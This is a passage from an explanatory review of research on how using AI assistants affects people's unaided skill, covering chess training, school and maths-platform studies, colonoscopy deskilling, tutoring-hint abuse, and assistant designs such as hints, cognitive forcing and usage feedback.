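None of these measures shows whether a person is becoming more able. Suppose Ana gets so good at using the assistant that she keeps all 20 of her right answers when its advice is wrong and accepts all 30 of its corrections when she is wrong. She scores 1.0 on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures and has no reliance or discrimination loss. She may have done this by checking each claim against its sources, without remembering much of what she read.

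Her first answers, given before she sees any advice, are a better guide to what she has learned. At the start, she got 60 out of 100 right. If she still gets 60 right on a similar set a month later, she has become excellent at judging the assistant's answers but no better at answering the questions herself.

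## What happens after weeks, months or years of use?

Even if Ana answers more questions correctly on her own after a year with the assistant, she might have improved as much, or more, by working alone. Researchers can rarely keep people away from an assistant for a year, so most long studies have to estimate what users would have achieved without it.

### Twelve weeks of chess

The most direct way to measure long-term effects is to randomly assign people to use a system or work without it for months, and to test everyone without it several times along the way. Repeated tests show whether a gap is growing. If the assistant group is four points behind after two weeks and still four points behind after twelve weeks, it probably lost ground early on. If the gap has grown to twelve points, the group has been learning more slowly throughout. For either conclusion to hold, the tests must be equally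 hard, few people can drop out, and nobody can get the same help elsewhere.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a long-term trial in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them 18 or younger, who trained at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. At important moments, an alert told them that the position contained an especially good move, without saying which. If they missed it, the program showed it afterwards. The only difference between the two groups was that half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*.

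INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30 per cent over 12 weeks, while players without the button improved by 64 per cent. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested people again some weeks after the training. A temporary reluctance to think therefore can't fully explain the gap, though it may explain the losses in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments.

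Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and eleven times a game by the last. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games than the other group. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 per cent fewer would have reduced a 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent. By that rough calculation, less practice explains a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from learning less in each game. The harm was concentrated in requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, while help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. The theory of desirable difficulties would predict this pattern, but players chose when to press the button, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation.

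The Turkish pupils mostly didn't notice that GPT Base was holding them back. The chess players did see this problem with their tips, but kept pressing the button anyway. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". Glessmer reports that 40 per cent of the players with the button chose to have no tips when asked what kind of training they would like in future. More motivated players were held back less, but stronger players were held back as much as weaker ones.

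Both groups had help from AI, so the experiment compares two ways of giving it. Club members who took no part in the study improved less than either group, but they were not a random sample and may have practised less. Even the players with the button probably improved at chess, but much less than they could have.

Effects on skill may depend on what people ask about as well as how often they ask. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed records of 52,000 players on a chess website. Players did better later if they sought AI feedback on their failures and worse if they sought it on their successes, but they were far more likely to ask about the successes.

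### Comparing changes instead of scores

When people decide for themselves whether to use an assistant, researchers can compare how much users and non-users change. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that two schools give the same unaided test every June, and School A introduces an assistant in September:

| | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A (assistant) | 60 | 62 | +2 |
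| School B (no assistant) | 50 | 58 | +8 |

If School A's pupils would have gained eight points without the assistant, as School B's did, the assistant reduced their gain by six points: (62 − 60) − (58 − 50) = −6. This loss would be easy to miss because School A improved and still has the higher score.

The subtraction removes School A's ten-point head start and anything that affects both schools equally, such as an easier test, but not the effect of something that happened at only one school. If School B also hired an excellent maths teacher that year, she may account for some of the six points. The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the assistant both schools would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the schools' scores moved together in earlier years.

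Schools or people often start using an assistant at different times. This *staggered introduction* makes it less likely that a single event explains the whole result, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose School B gets the assistant a year after School A and loses six points, while School A, in its second year, loses another three. Comparing B with A would show a loss of only three points. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group only with people who have not yet started.

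Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used a method of this kind to follow 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county over 30 months. By June 2025 about 80 per cent of them had used generative AI. Six months after pupils started using it, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher than they would have been without it, judging by pupils who never used it, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Losses took longer to appear on entrance exams, which cover several years of material. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam and 24 per cent lower on the high-school one.

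Several findings suggest that pupils were using AI to avoid the work. Users and non-users had almost identical scores before the users started using AI. The estimated loss on monthly exams was 5 per cent for those who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users also did about as well in exams.

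The size of the effect is hard to accept, though. The monthly average fell by 20 per cent, or 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large. For comparison, it cites a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. Averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, which inflates the figure, but the loss in maths alone was still 0.84 standard deviations. The homework time pupils saved was also only 5 or 6 per cent of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than other study does, and that pupils who skip it also learn less from their lessons.

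The dates raise a more serious doubt. In June 2025, pupils reported when they had first used generative AI, in some cases almost three years earlier. The largest losses, around 25 per cent, appear in early 2023 among pupils who said they had started five months before. They would have started in the autumn of 2022, the first of them before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Either these pupils had the date wrong or they were using a much weaker tool, and neither explanation fits well with a chatbot lowering their marks by a quarter. Perhaps some pupils lost interest in school and later dated their AI use from about that time.

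The World Bank article likewise suggests that other events may have both pushed pupils towards AI and lowered their marks. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users had a fall of 20 per cent within six months. That reply is weaker if trouble that lowers a pupil's marks also leads her to try AI, because she would then no longer count as a non-user. The result points in the same direction as the Turkish experiment, but the true loss is probably a good deal smaller than reported.

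### Word problems and graphs

Researchers can also compare two kinds of task instead of two groups of people. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. This is much harder when she has to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. If students began using chatbots to avoid work, their behaviour should have changed mainly on the word problems.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for this change in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Before ChatGPT, students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Afterwards, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems, or 27 per cent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9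 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On college placement tests, students also became faster at word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at solving them.

Saving time doesn't necessarily mean learning less, so the researchers measured learning with supervised placement tests that students take after a period of practice. Most of the questions adapt to the student, so the analysis covered only the roughly one in 30 that the platform adds independently. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems.

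*Odds* are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a student who gets 80 per cent right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by 25 per cent gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent right, a fall of only 5 percentage points. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the result with a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 per cent. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent reduction in the odds.

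On unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only likely reason for scores to fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones. But two separate causes could produce the same pattern. Students may have cheated with chatbots on the unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, made word problems harder for them on the supervised ones. The researchers had no record of anyone using AI, and they measured study time in different students from those who took the placement tests. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The evidence is strong that students changed how they study, but only suggestive that they learned less as a result.

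### Heavy and light users

Another approach is to compare people who used AI a lot with people who were equally good at the start but used it little or not at all. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 132 people, using much the same puzzles, procedure and simulated helper as the experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues. The session took about an hour, so the study provides no evidence about long-term use, but it shows how such comparisons work and how they can mislead.

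The researchers counted anyone who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles as a heavy user. They matched each of the 24 heavy users with a non-user who had been about as fast and accurate at the start. In the final puzzles, which everyone did alone, heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for their matches. The 36 light users did about as well as their own matches, or slightly better.

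People matched on starting skill can still learn at different speeds. Someone who is learning the puzzles slowly will probably ask for more help and do worse at the end, even if the help does no harm. Of the 72 non-users, 30 could have asked for help but didn't. Like the people who ignored GPT-5 in the fraction experiment, these 30 may have been unusually determined.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups in the same experiment is fairer and shows less harm. People who could ask for the positions of three objects did about as well afterwards, on average, as those with no helper. People who could ask for the position of only one did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.08).

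Among people who started out weaker, those with the more informative helper placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute at the end, compared with 3.36 for those without a helper. Yet they were slightly more convinced that they had found a strategy (4.37 against 4.13 on the survey's scale). This resembles the gap between confidence and skill that worries critics of AI, but with only about 20 people in each group, both differences could be chance.

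*Randomised encouragement* would deal with the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose a researcher offers a free subscription to a randomly chosen half of a company's staff. A year later, 70 per cent of the staff who got the offer use an assistant, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, and they score two points lower on average as a group on an unaided test. The offer changed the behaviour of only 40 per cent of people, so the effect on those people is −2/0.4 = −5 points. This calculation assumes that the offer affects scores only by changing who uses the assistant, so a subscription that came with a writing course would spoil the comparison. Nobody has to give up AI, so the researcher avoids METR's problem of developers who refused to work without it. No long study of unaided skill seems to have used this design.

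### Brain recordings from essay writers

A small study of essay writing has received far more attention than its evidence justifies. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions over several months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Scalp electrodes recorded the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. This may mean only that people in that group were doing less of the writing themselves.

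Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, the one relevant to lasting effects. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had been writing alone. But those people had already practised writing alone three times in the study, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time, so the difference could come from missing practice rather than damage from ChatGPT. A test of lasting harm would also need to compare the quality of unaided essays from before and after ChatGPT use, because brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone writes.

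### When the system goes down

An outage can show what users can do alone, without an experiment. Suppose customer-service workers take 40 minutes to resolve a problem before they get an assistant and 35 minutes with it. If they take 36 minutes during an outage, they have kept most of the gain. If they take 40, they have learned nothing from the assistant, and if they take 44, they have become worse than when they started.

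Using outages to measure skill works best if they come at random. If the software fails mostly at busy times, workers will look slower than they are. A short outage may also catch people off guard, so their performance reflects the disruption as well as their skill. Bans last longer, as when Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, but people can often get around them.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers whose employer had introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore. During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer. Contractor and Reyes also cite the study as evidence consistent with learning. The study is the best evidence that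 people can learn from an assistant while using it at work.

The job may help to explain the difference from the schools. Each suggestion was an example of a good reply, and the same problem would soon come up again with another customer, so workers had many chances to remember it. They also had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer. A pupil who copies a homework answer may not think about it again until the exam. But workers who deal with familiar complaints faster may be no better at handling new ones.

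### Doctors on days without AI

Doctors in some hospitals use AI on some days and not on others, so researchers can regularly sample their unaided work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date.

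In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the system (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

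These doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have been searching less carefully. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the system is on, and that habit may carry over to days when it is off.

The study had no group of doctors who never got the system, so we can't subtract such a group's change from the result, as we can with School B. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the patients probably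 remain, and notes that it isn't clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an unaided examination.

The workload also grew. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from before the system arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors who examine far more patients may hurry, which could explain part or possibly all of the fall. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

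The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six in the earlier period. But advanced adenomas and cancers are rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a change.

If the decline is real, it could also make trials overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they start using AI, and afterwards in 30 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it. A trial comparing days with and without AI would report a gain of eight percentage points, but the detection rate with AI would be only two points higher than before doctors started using it. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility, though Zhou finds it hard to assess without knowing which doctors in those trials had already used AI.

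#### A study that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. Three of the six got better and three got worse.

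This is the closest thing to a replication so far, but differences from the Polish study could explain the result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may wear off once the system is gone. AI had also not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The study also left out growths smaller than five millimetres, which may be the ones a less careful search would overlook.

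Pedersen and colleagues also describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held up over three years after the system arrived. Doctors may improve through ordinary experience in that time, which would hide a loss of skill. The three studies make a large and permanent loss look unlikely, but they don't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

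#### Trainees who start with AI

The doctors in Poland had learned their job long before the system arrived. Never-skilling would affect people who start using such a system before they have learned the job. The argument is that doctors learn to spot disease by making thousands of judgments themselves and finding out which were wrong. A trainee whose screen marks suspicious spots makes fewer of these judgments. She may qualify with excellent results while using the system, and then be responsible for catching its mistakes without having learned to see what it misses.

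Very little of this argument rests on medical data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' skills declined after they used AI. It was the Polish study, which included no trainees.

The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first. But about a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. The seven missed out on learning if similar doctors without AI would have reached 40 per cent, but not if detection rates level off after the first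 few hundred examinations, as some research suggests. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without AI, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The best evidence for never-skilling so far comes from outside medicine, from learners such as the chess players and the programmers new to Trio. They learned less when a complete answer was always available. However, they trained for between an hour and three months, whereas medical specialists train for years under supervisors who can take over or switch the system off. To find out whether trainee doctors have the same problem, a hospital could randomly assign some of them to do their first few hundred examinations without AI, then compare both groups' unaided work a year or two later.

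## Which assistant designs protect or build skill?

A hospital that makes its trainees work without AI protects their practice but takes away help they might have learned from. Designers have tried to preserve both by changing what help an assistant gives, when it gives that help, and what it shows people about how they use it.

A design protects skill if people who practise with it later do better alone than people who practise with a plain assistant. It builds skill only if they also do better than people who practise with no assistant. Few experiments have made both comparisons.

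### The assistance dilemma

Researchers who built tutoring software for schools faced this problem long before chatbots and call it the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help deprives a pupil of practice, but too little leaves her stuck. If she can't do 5/6 − 1/3, the software could wait, suggest finding a common denominator, show her that 1/3 is 2/6, or give her the answer, 1/2. Nobody has found a general rule for choosing, and the best choice probably changes as she learns.

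Showing a full solution is sometimes a good choice. In three studies of tutoring software, students who alternated between worked examples and problems learned no more than students who did only problems, but they learned more efficiently.

Letting pupils choose when to get hints doesn't remove the dilemma, because many choose badly. Some make several mistakes in a row without asking for a hint, and others ask for every hint available. Older tutors often gave a series of hints that ended with exactly what to type. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes pupils who clicked through the early hints too fast to read them, then studied the last one and typed the answer it gave. Aleven and colleagues (2006) found that 36 per cent of pupils' actions in one geometry unit were hint abuse, or 14 per cent if a burst of rapid clicks counts as one action.

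*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) examined how this habit relates to learning. Observers watched 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, use tutoring software on scatterplots for two lessons. They watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds and noted what the pupil was doing. Some pupils "gamed the system" by racing through the hints or by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepted an answer.

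The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44 per cent on the final test, while pupils whom the observers never saw gaming scored 78 per cent. The eight had also known much less at the start, but 24 other pupils who started just as low and never gamed scored 68 per cent. With so few pupils, the 24-point gap between these two low-starting groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), and the groups may have differed in other ways.

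Lost time is unlikely to explain the gap. Gaming took up only about 3 per cent of the lessons. Off-task chatting took up 11 per cent, yet its link with test scores was weaker and could be due to chance. Perhaps pupils gamed on the steps they most needed to practise.

### Giving hints, questions or counterarguments

The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment protected skill but didn't build it, since its users did about as well on the exam as pupils with no AI. Other tests of such designs have had similar results. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study of programming education by Bassner and colleagues, whose title begins "Less stress, better scores, same learning". In a school experiment, Blasco and Charisi (2024) compared chatbots that teach by asking questions with ones that don't. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that questions alone may engage pupils more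 without teaching them more.

Eleftheriou and colleagues themselves compared a plain chatbot with three others, using an academic concept and the coin-weighing puzzle:

- *Self-explanation.* After each answer, the chatbot asked people to explain it back in their own words, and corrected any misunderstanding.
- *Contrast.* The chatbot offered counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives, with questions about how they differed from the right one.
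- *Guided hints.* The chatbot pointed people to the next step and ignored requests for the final answer. They could press a button for a hint, or for the solution once they had made an attempt.

Self-explanation brought people's ratings of their own understanding closest to their marks. On the puzzle, the only task on which marks differed significantly between the groups, people who used guided hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than users of the plain chatbot. The other two designs raised marks by about 0.7 standard deviations, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The groups were small, so all these estimates are rough, and the largest is probably too high.

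The hints didn't make the puzzle feel harder. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups, although people with guided hints gave the lowest ratings. They also sent far more messages than users of the plain chatbot. Most of them never pressed the hint or solution button, perhaps because the conversation was helping them enough.

All three designs also gave shorter replies than the plain chatbot and offered summaries and quizzes that it lacked. Some of the benefit of "hints" may therefore have come from having less to read. People answered the questions right after the chat, and nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether guided hints build skill or only do less harm than a plain chatbot.

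### An AI tutor against a good physics class

A trial at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class, which is a higher standard than practice without AI. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the preliminary results. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues published the full study in 2025. They analysed 194 students in a physics course for life scientists. In one week, half took a lesson at home with the tutor while the other half attended a class, and the groups swapped the following week.

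Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The researchers reported that students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class. This implies that the average before the lessons was about 2.8, so students gained about 1.6 points from the AI lesson and 0.8 from the class.

The classes in Kestin and Miller's trial used active learning. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from active learning than from a lecture, but felt it was less effective. Kestin and Miller's students reported being more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor than in class, so a more effective lesson needn't be less pleasant. But feeling engaged or motivated is different from feeling competent, and the trial doesn't show whether students knew how much they had learned.

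The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT technology, but it guided students more than an empty chat window would. For each lesson, the teachers wrote detailed instructions based on research about teaching, and the screen listed a series of activities for students to work through. Miller stressed that this preparation kept the lessons accurate and well structured. Kestin warned that AI tutors "shouldn't 'think' for students".

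The chatbot was therefore only one part of the lesson the trial tested. Students at home could go at their own pace and get feedback on their own work, and the researchers think both helped. Miller added that in class, well-prepared students are sometimes bored while others struggle to keep up. The same activities with good written solutions might have produced some of the gain without AI. No group used plain ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much the teachers' instructions added. The trial covered only two lessons, and students may work harder with a new kind of tutor than they would by the end of a term.

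AI tutors that coach medical students through simulated operations have had smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis, combined four studies with 268 participants. Participants taught by an AI tutor scored 0.20 points higher on expert-rated technical skill than those taught by a human expert (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the reviewers had little certainty in this result. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* describes a trial with 70 students in which the AI tutor led to better performance than human teaching, and another with 124 in which the two did not differ significantly. An AI tutor that only matches a human expert could still be useful where experts are scarce.

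### Making people wait, ask or think first

An assistant can leave the full answer available but make it a little harder to get. In Maier and colleagues' fraction experiment, the assistant offered guidance first and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. The researchers had to instruct the language model carefully because it tended to give complete answers without being asked.

Fewer than 40 per cent of the people who had Maier and colleagues' assistant without any further feature ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas most of the assistant group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant may have done no clear damage because users had to ask for complete answers. That is plausible, but their result is also compatible with a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found.

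The system can also control when users get help. The chess players who saw the best move only after missing it improved more than those who could also ask for it beforehand. In one logic tutor, students who got unrequested hints when the software predicted they needed them did better on a later test than a control group, and solved the problems faster.

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they see or accept a system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it with 199 people. Participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in a pictured meal by replacing one ingredient with another of similar flavour. They either had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, which they could change after seeing the suggestion. For comparison, people also did the task without AI or with the suggestion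 and an explanation shown from the start.

The researchers made the AI misidentify the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. The table gives the share of meals for which people identified it correctly:

| | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference, apparently because it also led people to reject some good advice. When the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent when they saw the suggestion at once, by a rough calculation from the table.

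These all measure assisted performance. Participants did not have to improve another set of meals alone afterwards, so the experiment shows that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but not whether it builds skill. The theory of desirable difficulties suggests it might, at least when people have to commit to an answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a high *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy demanding mental work. It could therefore widen the gap between them and others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

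Less drastic versions have had mixed success. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked even better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. People could check explanations for both tasks against what was on the screen, which may be why full explanations helped here but increased trust in wrong answers to Kim and colleagues' factual questions. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

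### Showing people how they use the assistant

People could also choose to ask for fewer answers if they saw how their requests affected their practice. This idea predates chatbots, and Roll, Aleven and McLaren describe a version of it for tutoring software in *The Help Tutor*. Pupils often asked for too much or too little help, so an addition to the software compared their behaviour with a model of good help-seeking and gave them feedback.

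In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested two additions to an AI assistant: feedback on how participants were using it, and a points system that gave them fewer points the more help they asked for. They randomly assigned 704 participants to practise fractions with no assistant, the assistant alone, the assistant with feedback, the assistant with the points system, or the assistant with both.

The feedback was a short note that a language model wrote after each practice problem, based on the person's chat. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and gave them something to notice on the next problem, such as whether they could name the first step before opening the chat. A bar also showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The researchers told the model not to praise or blame people, comment on whether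 their answers were right, or tell them to use the assistant less. Any change in behaviour would then be more likely to reflect people's own decisions than obedience to the researchers.

Under the points system, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no help or only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

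| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that got feedback with the two assistant groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for the complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Averaged over all participants, it raised test scores by 5.3 percentage points.

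The evidence that feedback raised test scores is borderline. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it includes 1, which means no effect. The result is still significant (*p* = 0.030) because the researchers had announced in advance that they would test only for an improvement. A test that allowed for harm as well would give a *p* value of about 0.06. But the gain was about the same with the points system (six percentage points) as without it (five), which makes it a little more believable.

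Even if the gain is real, fewer requests for answers may not fully explain it. Feedback reduced requests for complete answers by about five percentage points. If each request did as much harm as its correlation with test scores suggests, that reduction would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.2, which is less than half of the measured effect on the scale the researchers used. The notes may also have made people think more about the method, or the pause may have helped by itself, since the other groups went straight on to the next problem. A group that read equally long notes about something else would have shown whether the content mattered.

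Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. About 38 per cent of people who got only feedback asked for at least one complete answer, almost the same as the 39 per cent of those with only the assistant. But after asking for one, people who got feedback asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who got no feedback.

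The points system made people use the assistant less but not better. Those with points but no feedback asked for help on 23 per cent fewer problems than those with only the assistant, but they requested the complete answer on 63 per cent of the problems where they asked for help. With feedback alone, the figure was 51 per cent. Points had no significant effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores, and the group with points alone had the lowest test score of the five groups. Asking for a hint did not reduce the points available, but some people may not have realised this. One asked for help "so i easily earn 5 points", although a hint would have left all ten available.

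The feedback did not improve calibration. People with feedback underestimated their test scores by 0.60 questions on average, about as much as people with only the assistant, and their metacognitive sensitivity was not significantly better. The notes seem to have changed how people practised without making them better judges of their own skill.

Feedback didn't clearly build skill, because the result of 67 per cent was too close to the 65 per cent for people who practised alone. Maier and colleagues point out that assistants that give hints have likewise prevented losses without producing gains over practice without AI. But whether an assistant produces gains seems to depend on how much help the comparison group gets. In the earlier experiment on maths help written by ChatGPT, people who got the help improved far more than those who got none. Maier and colleagues' control group saw the correct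 solution after every problem, which left less for an assistant to add.

The test also came right after a short session. People who get these notes every day for a year might stop reading them, or they might learn to ask better questions and no longer need the notes.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer versions of their assistants for learning, called Study Mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini and Learning Mode in Claude. According to Maier and colleagues, all three emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. This makes them more like the guided hints in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment than like notes about how a person uses AI.

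Learners have to opt into study modes, and they can still use ordinary chat if they just want the answer. The Turkish pupils had no such choice in their practice sessions. Students who copy homework answers would probably benefit most from a study mode but be the least likely to turn it on.

The tutors in Turkey and at Harvard also worked from material prepared for the particular problems or lesson. A general study mode may have only what the student types in or uploads, so the tutors' results may not apply to it.

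No randomised trial seems to have compared any of these three modes with both ordinary chat and no AI. A company could measure a mode's effect through randomised encouragement, by inviting a random half of its student users to try the mode and later testing both halves without AI.

Maier and colleagues propose building their kind of feedback into ordinary assistants, so users don't have to choose a special mode. For example, the assistant could give a student the answer to her fifth integration problem of the week, then point out which step it keeps doing for her and offer practice on it. This version is untested, and it would work only if the assistant could detect that she was trying to learn.

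### Objections to withholding answers

Withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and even make them rely on the system more, according to research that Maier and colleagues cite. One of their own participants, who had to divide 1/2 by 3/5 and then subtract 1/9, shows how this might happen. The participant asked how to begin, got a hint about the division, and tried 1/3 and then 2/4. Both times the assistant replied that the answer was wrong and that the subtraction needed redoing, without explaining the mistake. The participant then asked for the answer, 13/18. Refusing to give it would have frustrated the participant and probably taught them nothing.

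One could reply that this was a bad hint and that a good tutor would have asked to see the working. The workload ratings in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment also suggest that hints don't have to be unpleasant, though most participants were university students. But a system that gives hints still needs a way to help people who remain stuck. It could show the full solution after two serious attempts and then set a similar problem. Pupils could get around that rule by typing two random numbers, so the software would also have to check whether each attempt was serious.

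Feedback avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't withhold anything. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who were less confident about fractions, or who enjoyed mental effort less, asked for more complete answers. The researchers found no evidence that feedback helped these people less than others, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

People can also get around restrictions. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI teaching assistants with optional guardrails, by Kapoor and colleagues, as evidence that users may bypass restrictions when unrestricted help is available. A school can restrict its own tutor but not the chatbot on a pupil's phone, so trials in supervised classrooms may overstate how well guardrails would work at home. People also skip optional exercises. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' contrast design, the chatbot offered about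 2.5 quizzes per task, and people answered fewer than one.

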